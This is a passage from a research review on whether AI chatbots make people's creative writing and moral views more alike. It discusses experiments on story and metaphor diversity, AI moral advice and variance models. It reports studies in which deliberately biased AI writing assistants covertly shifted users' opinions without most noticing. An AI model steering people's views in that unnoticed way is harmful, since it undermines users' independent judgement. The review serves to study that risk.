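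The participants also encountered AI in different ways. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for an AI idea when they needed somewhere to start, and most built on what they got. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed participants AI ideas they had not requested, mixed in with human ones. They call this passive exposure and suggest that it may spark new ideas, whereas actively working with a model may reduce variety. Suggesting a one-line use for a shoe, as their participants did, also requires much less commitment than writing a story. Their volunteers came largely from Reddit and a newsletter for creative professionals, so they may have been unusually keen to be original.

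Either situation could arise in a family. A daughter who asks a chatbot about her father's care, when she would otherwise have thought about it by herself, is in roughly the same position as the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study. But if she and her brothers have been repeating the same two arguments to each other for a year, a chatbot that mentions a third could add to the range of views in that family, even if it mentions the same third argument to every other family that asks.

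### Varied suggestions

Wan and Kalman suspected that Dohi and Hauser's writers produced more similar stories because the AI gave them such similar ideas. They gave GPT-4 one of the original instructions 30 times, asking for a story about an adventure on a different planet. The resulting plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100.

They then created ten fictional authors, or personas, with different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and tastes, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots in the style of each. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean whose plots featured inflatable balloon animals and a floating hotel. The least distinctive was Elena, an entrepreneurial North American. Wan and Kalman suggest that her outlook may be close to what is common in the models' training data.

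Next, 97 people wrote stories with access to no plots, one plot or up to five plots from this varied collection. The average similarity scores were 90.6, 90.1 and 90.2, and the differences were not statistically significant. Another analysis found that stories were more varied when writers had access to one plot, but a more cautious analysis of the same data did not confirm this. Wan and Kalman acknowledge that the study was small, with only a 55.4% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

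The result is therefore weak evidence that varied AI ideas increase diversity, but better evidence that they need not reduce it much. The reported figures imply that access to one plot is unlikely to have raised similarity by more than about half a point, compared with 0.87 points in the original experiment. But the personas may not fully explain the difference, because the new study used a newer model and had no group that received plots generated with the original instruction.

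### Who supplies the idea

Varied suggestions are one way to limit convergence. Another is for people to have their own idea before the model contributes, according to *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as the most boring class they had ever sat through, using the form "It feels like … This is because …". One group worked without AI. Another saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing. A third wrote the metaphor unaided and then saw five suggested explanations for it.

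About half the writers were native English speakers, and the others had 34 different first languages. Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same subject in the same condition. Higher scores mean less diversity:

| Role of AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Helped explain the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

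AI ideas made the metaphors clearly more alike, but AI help with the explanation had no detectable effect on them. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they could draw on imagery from other languages. This difference almost vanished when AI supplied the ideas. That would be worrying if it held more widely, because the people who contributed most to the variety would also lose the most. But the direct test of whether AI ideas narrowed the gap between the two groups was not significant, so this finding is tentative.

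The language people worked in may also matter. Non-native speakers in the AI conditions could use their first language and have the AI translate their answers, and 37% did so. Their metaphors were the most varied on average, but people who chose this option may already have differed from the others.

When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors together with their explanations, they found that answers had also converged in the group that had help with the explanations, at least as much as in the group with AI ideas. The underlying ideas remained varied, but people expressed them in a similar way.

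Independent raters preferred some features of the AI-assisted work, so writers have a reason to use AI even though it makes their work more alike. AI ideas made metaphors seem more fitting and better explained, for both native and non-native speakers. Most of the improvement in novelty and surprise came from the weakest metaphors, and the best ones gained little or nothing.

### Style and perspective

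*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that style converges outside the laboratory too, with the variance of writing complexity falling by 21% to 50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a typical text's distance from the average fell by about 11% to 29%. That is still a substantial change, but it doesn't show that opinions converged, since two people can write equally complex prose in defence of opposite views about a care home.

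*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) claims that language models homogenise perspectives and reasoning as well as language. It argues that people who rely on models for writing and problem-solving may gradually adopt the patterns that models favour in place of more personal ways of thinking. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a loss of variety in style does not establish it, because Dong and Yakura's results show that wording can converge while ideas stay varied.

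### Alike compared with what?

Some researchers have measured how alike the models' outputs are. The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), used 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 replies to each from more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

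In their most striking example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 replies on a two-dimensional map and saw two clusters. Replies in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*. They put a similar request to 15 more recent models, collected 750 replies and had another language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies contained several metaphors.

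Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the description of the replies as two clusters, but the replies are still very concentrated. The effective number of metaphors, calculated with the same entropy formula as the effective number of views, was 6.2. Most of that variety came from models that offered several options. Among the 617 replies that settled on one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85.1% chose the river. The river's share was higher, at 90.2%, in the replies that Jiang and colleagues shared from their own study. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which made it an unusually favourable example for the original claim.

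The long tail of less common metaphors shows that models can produce alternatives without retraining. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

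Their more general criticism concerns the similarity scores. For scale, Jiang and colleagues reported that replies to unrelated requests typically have a similarity of only about 0.11. But any two replies to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. A reply that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief will therefore score far above 0.11, even though they express different ideas.

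Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of replies that answered the same request but expressed different ideas. They identified the ideas both by grouping the replies' embeddings and by having a language model label the texts. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from the replies answering the same question.

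In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all pairs of replies to the same request had a similarity score above 0.8, roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This gap could even understate how alike the models are, because the pairs with different ideas also came from models and may share a house style. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that replies to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

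Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since at least the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 80% of people would do the same when asked, the models are reproducing a human habit, but if only 20% would, the models are much narrower than the people they may influence. A similarity score for AI replies is weak evidence of homogenisation until someone has measured human replies to the same request in the same way. The right comparison depends on the use. For factual answers, it might be the range of pages that a web search returns.

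Collecting such a baseline has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and left them out. Dong and Yakura tried to prevent this by ending a session when a participant repeatedly switched to another tab or window.

Their experiment supplies part of the missing comparison. They gave three language models a profile of each human writer, including age, education, first language and political orientation, and had the models complete the same metaphor tasks in that person's place. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, including the one that had used AI ideas. The most diverse model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75.3% as diverse as people working without AI. Raising the temperature increased diversity a little. Only one setting increased it much more, and it did so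 partly by producing nonsense, with about one word in seven not a real word. These results cover only short metaphors about four unpleasant experiences, but they suggest that the models' narrowness is more than an artefact of the measure. Russo and colleagues also compared models with people, in their case Reddit commenters, and found similar narrowness in the models' moral reasons.

### From stories to moral questions

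According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026), in most of this research a person remains responsible for the whole task and the AI supplies suggestions. Moral advice usually works the same way, since the daughter who asks about her father still has to decide what to do. But her situation would also have to resemble the creative experiments in several other ways for their results to apply to her.

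For these findings to apply to moral advice, the person asking would have to be as open to suggestion as a writer facing a blank page. Few people have firm convictions about what should happen in an eight-sentence story set on another planet, so they lose nothing by accepting the first good idea. On moral questions, people often have beliefs from their upbringing, religion or experience, and they may lose something by changing them. Someone who already believes that children must care for their parents, and only wants a chatbot's help explaining this to her brother, is more like the writers who polished their own metaphors. The chatbot might change her wording more than her view, although some experiments have found that writing assistants can also shift opinions. Someone who has no idea what to do is more like the writers who asked for a plot. The creative experiments don't show how many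 people seeking moral advice are in each position.

Moral advice also has a different purpose from creative writing. Dong and Yakura told their writers to avoid clichés, and raters in several of the studies gave credit for novelty. By those standards, a metaphor that everyone produces is a failure. People don't judge advice about a care home by how surprising it is, and many would be glad to hear that it matched what thoughtful people usually say. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) makes a related argument that we should judge the diversity of research ideas by the function of the task and not only by how much the wording varies. A writer has some reason to depart from the AI's suggestion to stand out, while a person who wants to do the right thing may take agreement between several chatbots as a sign that the answer is correct. This difference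 could make convergence stronger in ethics than in fiction.

Embeddings are also a poor way to compare moral views. "He should move into the care home" and "He should not move into the care home" share a subject and almost all their words, so they would probably score as highly similar. Two arguments for the same verdict could score lower if one mentioned God and the other money. A study of moral homogenisation would need to record people's verdicts and reasons directly and compare them with those of similar people who had not consulted an AI.

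What people write can also differ from what they believe. Doshi and Hauser measured only stories, so their experiment doesn't show whether the writers' imaginations narrowed. Someone who borrows a plot one day may invent an entirely different one the next. Likewise, a borrowed moral argument matters for the diversity of moral views only if the borrower comes to believe it.

The findings probably apply better to moral reasons than to moral verdicts. There are only a few possible verdicts on the care home, and people often have one in mind before they ask. The relevant considerations are much more open-ended, like plots or metaphors, and a person can easily run out of them. If thousands of undecided sons and daughters ask a chatbot what to consider, and it keeps bringing up autonomy and well-being, their reasons may become more alike even if they still disagree about whether their fathers should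 move.

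## Do people change their moral views after hearing an AI's?

In experiments, people's moral judgements usually move towards an AI's advice. They move a lot in artificial trolley dilemmas and less in everyday ones. In one study, much of the change remained two weeks later. But most of these studies report how far the average judgement moved, and the average can move without people agreeing more. Where the published figures make it possible to check, people were often as divided after hearing the AI's advice as before, and sometimes more divided.

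### Contradictory advice about a trolley

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

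A week later, the researchers showed these answers to people in the United States who had to judge one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a person can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one answer, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

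The advice influenced people's judgments in both dilemmas, and more strongly in the bridge dilemma. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the researchers' follow-up paper, reports that among people who knew the bridge advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading an argument against it. When the same words were attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The gap between the two arguments was therefore 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the adviser. Krügel and colleagues describe these effects as almost the same, but the difference only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so the label may have mattered a little.

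Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements participants believed they would have made also depended on which advice they had read, so many must have been mistaken. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same without advice.

The researchers recruited 1,851 people and analysed 767 of them (41%). As preregistered, they excluded anyone who could not correctly identify, at the end of the survey, both who had given the advice and what it had recommended. The result therefore describes people who had read and remembered the advice. If the advice had no influence on the other 59%, the gap of 38 points shrinks to about 16 across everyone recruited. That figure may underestimate the effect in ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot their own question presumably read the reply.

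The exclusion could also have exaggerated the effect among those who remained. The researchers assigned the advice at random, but the check came afterwards, and people may remember a recommendation better if they agree with it. Suppose that the advice changed nobody's mind and that 27% of people approved of pushing the stranger. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) found that share in Japan before giving any advice. Suppose also that people who agreed with the advice were twice as likely to pass the check. Of those who passed, 43% would then approve after an argument for pushing and 16% after an argument against it, a gap of 27 points even though the advice had no effect. But this could produce 63% approval only if people who agreed were more than four times as likely to pass as people who disagreed. That seems implausible, so the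 exclusion probably exaggerated a real effect.

The May 2023 follow-up used only the bridge dilemma and tested whether ChatGPT's arguments had persuaded people or whether the recommendation alone was enough. Half the participants read one of ChatGPT's original answers, and the other half read the same recommendation with the arguments deleted. The analysis covered 1,269 people who had passed the same two checks. With ChatGPT's arguments, 70% approved of pushing the stranger when advised to and 27% when advised not to. Without the arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%. The differences between advice with and without arguments were not statistically significant, and neither were those for advice from a moral adviser.

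The researchers suggest that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and accept any advice that lets them escape one. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), says only that this might be so. Neither experiment measured discomfort or relief. By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side, so both experiments show how people respond to such advice, not what a chatbot would now tell them.

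### Promises, parties and second-hand laptops

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others instead of trolley problems, which few people will ever face. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. People answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

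In their first study, 189 people in the UK judged six such dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious person with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Believing that the adviser was human made no detectable difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (58 against 51 out of 100). Their answers leaned towards the selfish advice even though they rated its quality at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

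The second study, with 490 participants, tested whether an adviser's record matters. People first judged a dilemma and then tried out a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with special instructions. It gave half of them sensible advice and the other half nearly useless advice. For example, it suggested daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to a participant whose teammates were not doing their share of the work. People rated the sensible version's quality 3.4 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on the original dilemma, and people judged it again.

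Those who had used the good version moved about 6 points towards altruism after altruistic advice and about 18 points towards selfishness after selfish advice. Those who had used the bad version moved by similar amounts, with no significant difference between the two groups. The study used only two dilemmas, which the researchers had picked because advice had worked on them in the first study, so the shifts are probably larger than they would be for an everyday question.

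In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice, in one of three forms. The first gave good reasons. The second gave no reasons and restated the facts of the dilemma after the recommendation to keep the length similar. The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little. The combined average for people who read good reasons or no reasons fell from 25.3 before the advice to 16.9 after it, and this change accounted for 13% of the relevant variation in their answers (partial η² = 0.13). The difference between those two forms was not significant.

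Good reasons may still add something to the effect of a recommendation. People who read the bare recommendation moved 6.9 points, which implies a shift of about 10 points for those who read good reasons. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final answers, or about 9 points, so they could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points. However, most of the effect evidently did not depend on the reasons.

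Absurd reasons had the opposite effect, moving people 6.9 points away from the advice and towards altruism. The researchers had not predicted this and ask readers to treat it with caution. They conclude that people follow a recommendation if nothing about it looks obviously wrong, a form of moral deference that involves some checking but little understanding.

AI advice can make people's verdicts more alike while their reasons stay as varied as they were. For example, a participant who changes her answer about the laptop after reading a recommendation that came without an argument has gained no new reason. The experiments on creative writing, by contrast, suggested that people's reasons could converge more readily than their verdicts.

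### How far people move

These experiments allow a rough estimate of the influence weight. If a person whose view is x hears advice a and moves a fraction w of the way towards it, the new view is x + w(a − x). Two similar groups that hear opposite advice, a and b, will then end up w(a − b) apart on average. Dividing by the distance between the two pieces of advice gives the influence weight:

w = (average after a − average after b) / (a − b)

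The calculation does not require knowing what people thought beforehand. For a yes-or-no question, w is the share of people who give whichever answer they are advised to give, provided nobody deliberately answers against the advice.

| Experiment | Dilemma | Difference | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, advice from ChatGPT | Pushing a stranger | 63% against 25% | 0.38 |
| Their follow-up, with reasons | Pushing a stranger | 70% against 27% | 0.43 |
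| Their follow-up, without reasons | Pushing a stranger | 77% against 23% | 0.54 |
| Landes and colleagues, first study | Six everyday conflicts | 13 points out of 100 | 0.13 |
| Their second study, good adviser | Selling a laptop or a car | 24 points out of 100 | 0.24 |

The third study by Landes and colleagues had no altruistic advice. People began 75 points from the selfish end of the scale and moved 8 points towards it, which gives a weight of 0.11. These estimates assume that the advice recommended the very end of the scale. If people took it as a milder recommendation, the true weights are higher.

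The trolley figures come only from people who could remember the advice, which accounts for part of the contrast. The rest may arise because people have far more experience with making promises to relatives than with using a stranger's body to stop a trolley.

The experiment by Tamura and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to judge both trolley dilemmas, then showed each of them ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite view. 32% reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma. People who had found a judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, people with little confidence in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it. Neither trust in AI nor previous use of a chatbot made a detectable difference.

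The percentages themselves are less informative. An experimenter reminded the participants of their first answer, had them read the counterargument aloud and then asked again, which may have pressured them to give way. No comparison group judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument, so we do not know how many people would have wavered anyway.

A daughter who has argued with her brothers for a year about their father's care is probably less open to a chatbot's advice than any of these averages suggest. Someone whose father fell last night and who has never thought about his care may be more open to it.

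### Duties, consequences and a two-week delay

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in people's moral outlook, which may stay the same even when a person changes one answer. They set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being.

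To measure people's outlook, the researchers used 20 dilemmas in which someone could cause harm. In ten of them the harm produces a greater overall benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten a similar harm produces less benefit, and both principles reject it. The method, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced, turns the answers into two scores:

U = (share of harms rejected when the principles agree) − (share rejected when they conflict)

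D = (share rejected when the principles conflict) / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person's answers depend on the benefits, and D measures how consistently the person rejects harm when the benefits do not decide the answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms where the principles agree and six of the ten where they conflict has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86. The researchers then appear to have rescaled the scores to average about zero across each study.

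In the first study, participants answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and answered again. They averaged about 49 exchanges. Two weeks after that, they answered once more without a chatbot. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people who began. Most of the others were excluded for missing a session.

The two groups had almost identical scores at the start. Straight after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot had much higher D scores than the other group (d = 0.90, where d is the difference in standard deviations), and people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot had much higher U scores (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in D scores had shrunk by about two-fifths and the gap in U scores by about a quarter, which is more than the "slight"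 decay the paper describes, though both gaps were still substantial for a single session.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the conversations affected people's answers. But the study had no group that answered the dilemmas three times without talking to a chatbot. Repetition alone might have changed people's answers, so the study cannot show how much each chatbot changed its users' answers.

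A more serious problem is that people were tested on the same dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot. They had spent several minutes working out an answer to each of the 20, and might just have remembered those answers. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit the effect of memory, and they take the lasting change as a sign that people had made the principles their own. New dilemmas in the third session would have tested directly whether they had.

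Their second study partly fills both gaps. Its 274 participants, all in the United States, included a group that answered the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot had higher D scores (d = 0.77) and lower U scores (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised U scores (d = 0.67) and barely changed D scores.

All the participants then rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, none of which the chatbots had discussed. On a seven-point scale, the rise in deontological scores was associated with lower agreement on ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The estimated effects on agreement ranged from about −0.2 for restrictions on gun ownership to −0.5 for free choice on abortion. The list mixed left- and right-leaning policies, since it also included torture of terrorists and compulsory military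 service. The researchers suggest that voting for a new policy feels like doing something that might be wrong, while leaving things alone does not. If so, a chatbot that argued from duties would push people further toward existing policies, which chatbots already favor in their own advice. The rise in utilitarian scores had no significant effect on responses to any policy.

The evidence for these policy results is weaker than for the rest. They come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on people's scores by the relationship between those scores and people's views on a policy. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign the scores, and people who score high on D may dislike abortion or gun control for reasons unrelated to the conversation. The estimates also cover only one way a chatbot might affect support for a policy, not the total change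 in support.

The experiments show how much a consistent adviser can change people's moral views in a long session. Ordinary chatbots do not argue for one moral theory across 20 dilemmas in a row, so the effect may be close to an upper limit for everyday use. It is also possible that a year of daily conversations could have a larger effect.

### Suggestions while writing

People can also adopt an AI's view without asking for advice. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study in which the information scientist Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant whose suggested sentence completions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without the assistant to write a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards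 that they agreed with it.

Jakesch also worked on a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., *Science Advances*, March 2026). In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. An AI assistant offered completions that the researchers had deliberately biased towards one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards that side. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them.

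Scientific American reported that even people who used none of the suggested text shifted their views, so reading the suggestions explains part of the effect. But writing with the assistant influenced people more than reading the same suggestions as ordinary text. The researchers conclude that people absorbed the assistant's viewpoint partly by building it into their own sentences. For example, a son who lets an assistant finish his email to his sister about their father's care may end up arguing for something he had not yet decided.

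The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the effect. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who said in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (Neuroscience News) that such warnings can protect people against misinformation. One possible explanation is that a warning helps people reject claims they can recognise as false, but they can't recognise a suggested opinion on the death penalty as false in the same way.

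The failure is also consistent with the other experiments. Krügel and colleagues named ChatGPT as the source, Landes and colleagues gave people good reason to distrust AdviceAI, and Tamura and colleagues measured people's general trust in AI. None of these made a clear difference. In this set of studies, only plainly ridiculous advice put people off.

The writing experiments used assistants that were biased by design and measured attitudes soon after people finished writing. They show how a biased assistant could spread its view, but they don't show that ordinary assistants are biased.

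### A moved average and a narrowed spread

Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position", meaning that people moved closer to the AI on average. Homogenisation would require people to move closer to one another, which does not follow from that average shift.

Suppose that two sisters and a brother rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it would be to move their father into a care home. Their answers are 20, 50 and 80, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 24.5. They then ask a chatbot that strongly favours the move. Here are three ways in which the average could rise to 60:

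| What happens | New answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 10 | 30, 60, 90 | 24.5 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 100 | 36, 60, 84 | 19.6 |
| Only the undecided sibling moves | 20, 80, 80 | 28.3 |

The spread of views stayed the same in the first family, narrowed in the second and widened in the third, where no one holds the middle position any more. A study that reported only averages would describe all three families in the same way.

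Lyu and colleagues did not test for a change in spread, but they published the standard deviations of people's scores. In their first study these were:

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | D | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Deontological | U | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Utilitarian | D | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Utilitarian | U | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

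Everyone in a group had talked to the same chatbot, which argued from the same principles throughout. One of these four numbers fell very slightly and the other three rose, and after two weeks all four were above their starting point. If uniform advice made people more alike, the numbers should have fallen.

The second study allows a fairer comparison because it included people who had no chatbot. The standard deviations of their scores were 0.81 for D and 0.77 for U. They were almost the same in the group with the deontological chatbot, at 0.82 for both, but higher in the group with the utilitarian chatbot, at 1.20 for D and 1.04 for U. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference in U this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, by a standard test.

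Some of this widening may come from the scoring method. Calculating D involves dividing by 1 − U, so a single answer can change D a lot when U is close to 1. A person who rejects all ten harms on which the principles agree and one of the ten on which they conflict has a U of 0.9 and a D of 1. If she accepts one of the first ten, her D falls to 0.5. For someone who rejects six of the conflicting harms, the same change lowers D from 1 to only 0.86. A chatbot that raises people's U scores therefore makes their D scores more erratic. Calculating U involves no division, so its wider spread is harder to attribute to the scoring method.

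As the third family in the example suggests, some participants may have adopted utilitarian reasoning wholesale while others kept their original views. This would both raise the average and widen the differences between people. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine who was most easily influenced. Tamura and colleagues found that difficulty and low confidence made people more likely to change their minds, which is consistent with this explanation.

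The everyday dilemmas show a similar pattern. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's answers rose from 31.5 to 34.8 when they read selfish advice with good reasons or none, while the average fell. Their answers had started well towards the altruistic end of the scale, and the advice moved some of them towards the middle, where there is more room to differ. Altruistic advice might have reduced the spread by pushing answers up against the end of the scale, but the study did not include any.

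Small studies can easily miss changes in the spread of moral views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standard deviation 10% lower in one group than in a separate group, a researcher would need about 700 people in each. The groups in the studies by Lyu and colleagues had between 60 and 97 people, so the results can rule out a dramatic narrowing but not a modest one.

For yes-or-no judgements, the proportion who say yes determines the spread. If that proportion is p, the variance is

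variance = p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.25, when people are evenly split, and it falls to 0 when everyone agrees. Twice the variance is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. For the bridge dilemma, the two experiments with ChatGPT's answers give:

| Source of advice | Approve if told to push | p(1 − p) | Approve if told not to | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first experiment | 63% | 0.23 | 25% | 0.19 |
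| Moral adviser, first experiment | 72% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 0.21 | 27% | 0.20 |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 0.19 | 18% | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.18 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 0.17 | 19% | 0.15 |

Neither experiment included people who received no advice, so there is no proper baseline. Tamura and colleagues found 27% approval before their participants saw any counterargument, which corresponds to a variance of 0.20. Their study took place in another country and used a different answer scale, so it allows only rough comparisons.

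Compared with that figure, advice not to push the stranger left the spread about the same or narrowed it, because it supported what most people already thought. Advice to push changed the average much more, but its effect on the spread was less predictable. It turned a majority against pushing into a majority in favor. A population in which 73% approve is exactly as divided as one in which 27% do, so many people could change their minds while the amount of disagreement barely changed. With ChatGPT's reasons, the group became slightly more divided than the baseline.

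Much of the advice in these experiments was unpopular. Most people oppose pushing a stranger off a bridge to save others, and most of those judging the laptop dilemma leaned towards keeping the promise. Testing unpopular advice makes sense because persuasion is easier to detect when people start out disagreeing. But real chatbots usually agree with the majority where there is one, and such advice is more likely to narrow the range of moral views. The experiments may therefore understate this risk.

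On a question that divides people evenly, a survey could show a clear change in average opinion for some time before it showed any loss of disagreement. If approval of moving a father into a care home rose from 50% to 60%, the variance in answers would fall only from 0.25 to 0.24. A rise from 80% to 90% would lower it from 0.16 to 0.09.

In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, unlike in the others, the AI always disagreed with the participant, so different people heard different answers. Tamura and colleagues do not report how many people changed their view in each direction. If the rate was the same in both directions, approval of diverting the trolley would have gone from 65% to 55%, and approval of pushing the stranger from 27% to 44%. Opinion on both dilemmas would have ended close to evenly split, with a variance of about 0.25, even though about a third of the participants had adopted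 the AI's view.

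## Does moral diversity survive if different users get different answers?

Varied answers protect moral diversity mainly when they follow differences that already exist among users. If chatbots vary their advice at random, the views of people who follow it may still move closer together, and some of the remaining disagreement will depend on which answer each person happened to get rather than on conviction. A chatbot that repeats users' own views back to them preserves their disagreements, but only because nobody learns anything from it. Some philosophers hope that a personalised moral adviser that works from each user's own values could do better, while others doubt it.

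### An averaging model

A simple model helps to compare these patterns of answers. It is an illustration, not a forecast for any real population. Suppose every view about moving a father into a care home has a place on a line. The average view is at 0, views to the left lean towards leaving him at home, and views to the right lean towards moving him. As in the earlier estimates, a user at x who hears answer a moves according to the influence weight w:

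new view = (1 − w)x + wa

If w is 0.3, a daughter at 2 who hears an answer at 0 ends up at 1.4.

The spread of views in the whole population depends on three more quantities. The standard deviation of users' views before they ask is σ, the standard deviation of the answers they receive is τ, and the correlation between those views and answers is ρ. The correlation ranges from −1, if users always get answers from the opposite side, to 1, if the answers line up perfectly with their views. It is 0 if the views and answers are unrelated.

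Multiplying a set of numbers by a constant multiplies their variance by the square of that constant. When two quantities are added, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which is the correlation times the two standard deviations. Therefore

new variance = (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ² + 2w(1 − w)ρστ

The first term is what remains of the users' own differences. The second is the variety the answers add, and the third is the extra spread that arises when the answers lean the same way as the users' views.

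The table sets σ to 1 and w to 0.3. The experiments on moral advice gave weights of at most 0.24 for everyday conflicts, so 0.3 is probably too high for ordinary advice.

| Pattern of answers | τ | ρ | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | 0 | none | 0.49 |
| Random answers, unrelated to users' views | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Two rival systems at +1 and −1, users assigned at random | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
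| The same two systems, each user picks the nearer | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Perfect mirroring | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If a chatbot gives every user the same answer, about half the variance in their views disappears, whichever answer it gives. A chatbot that always recommends the care home and one that always opposes it would shift the average view in opposite directions but reduce the variance equally.

### What random variation preserves

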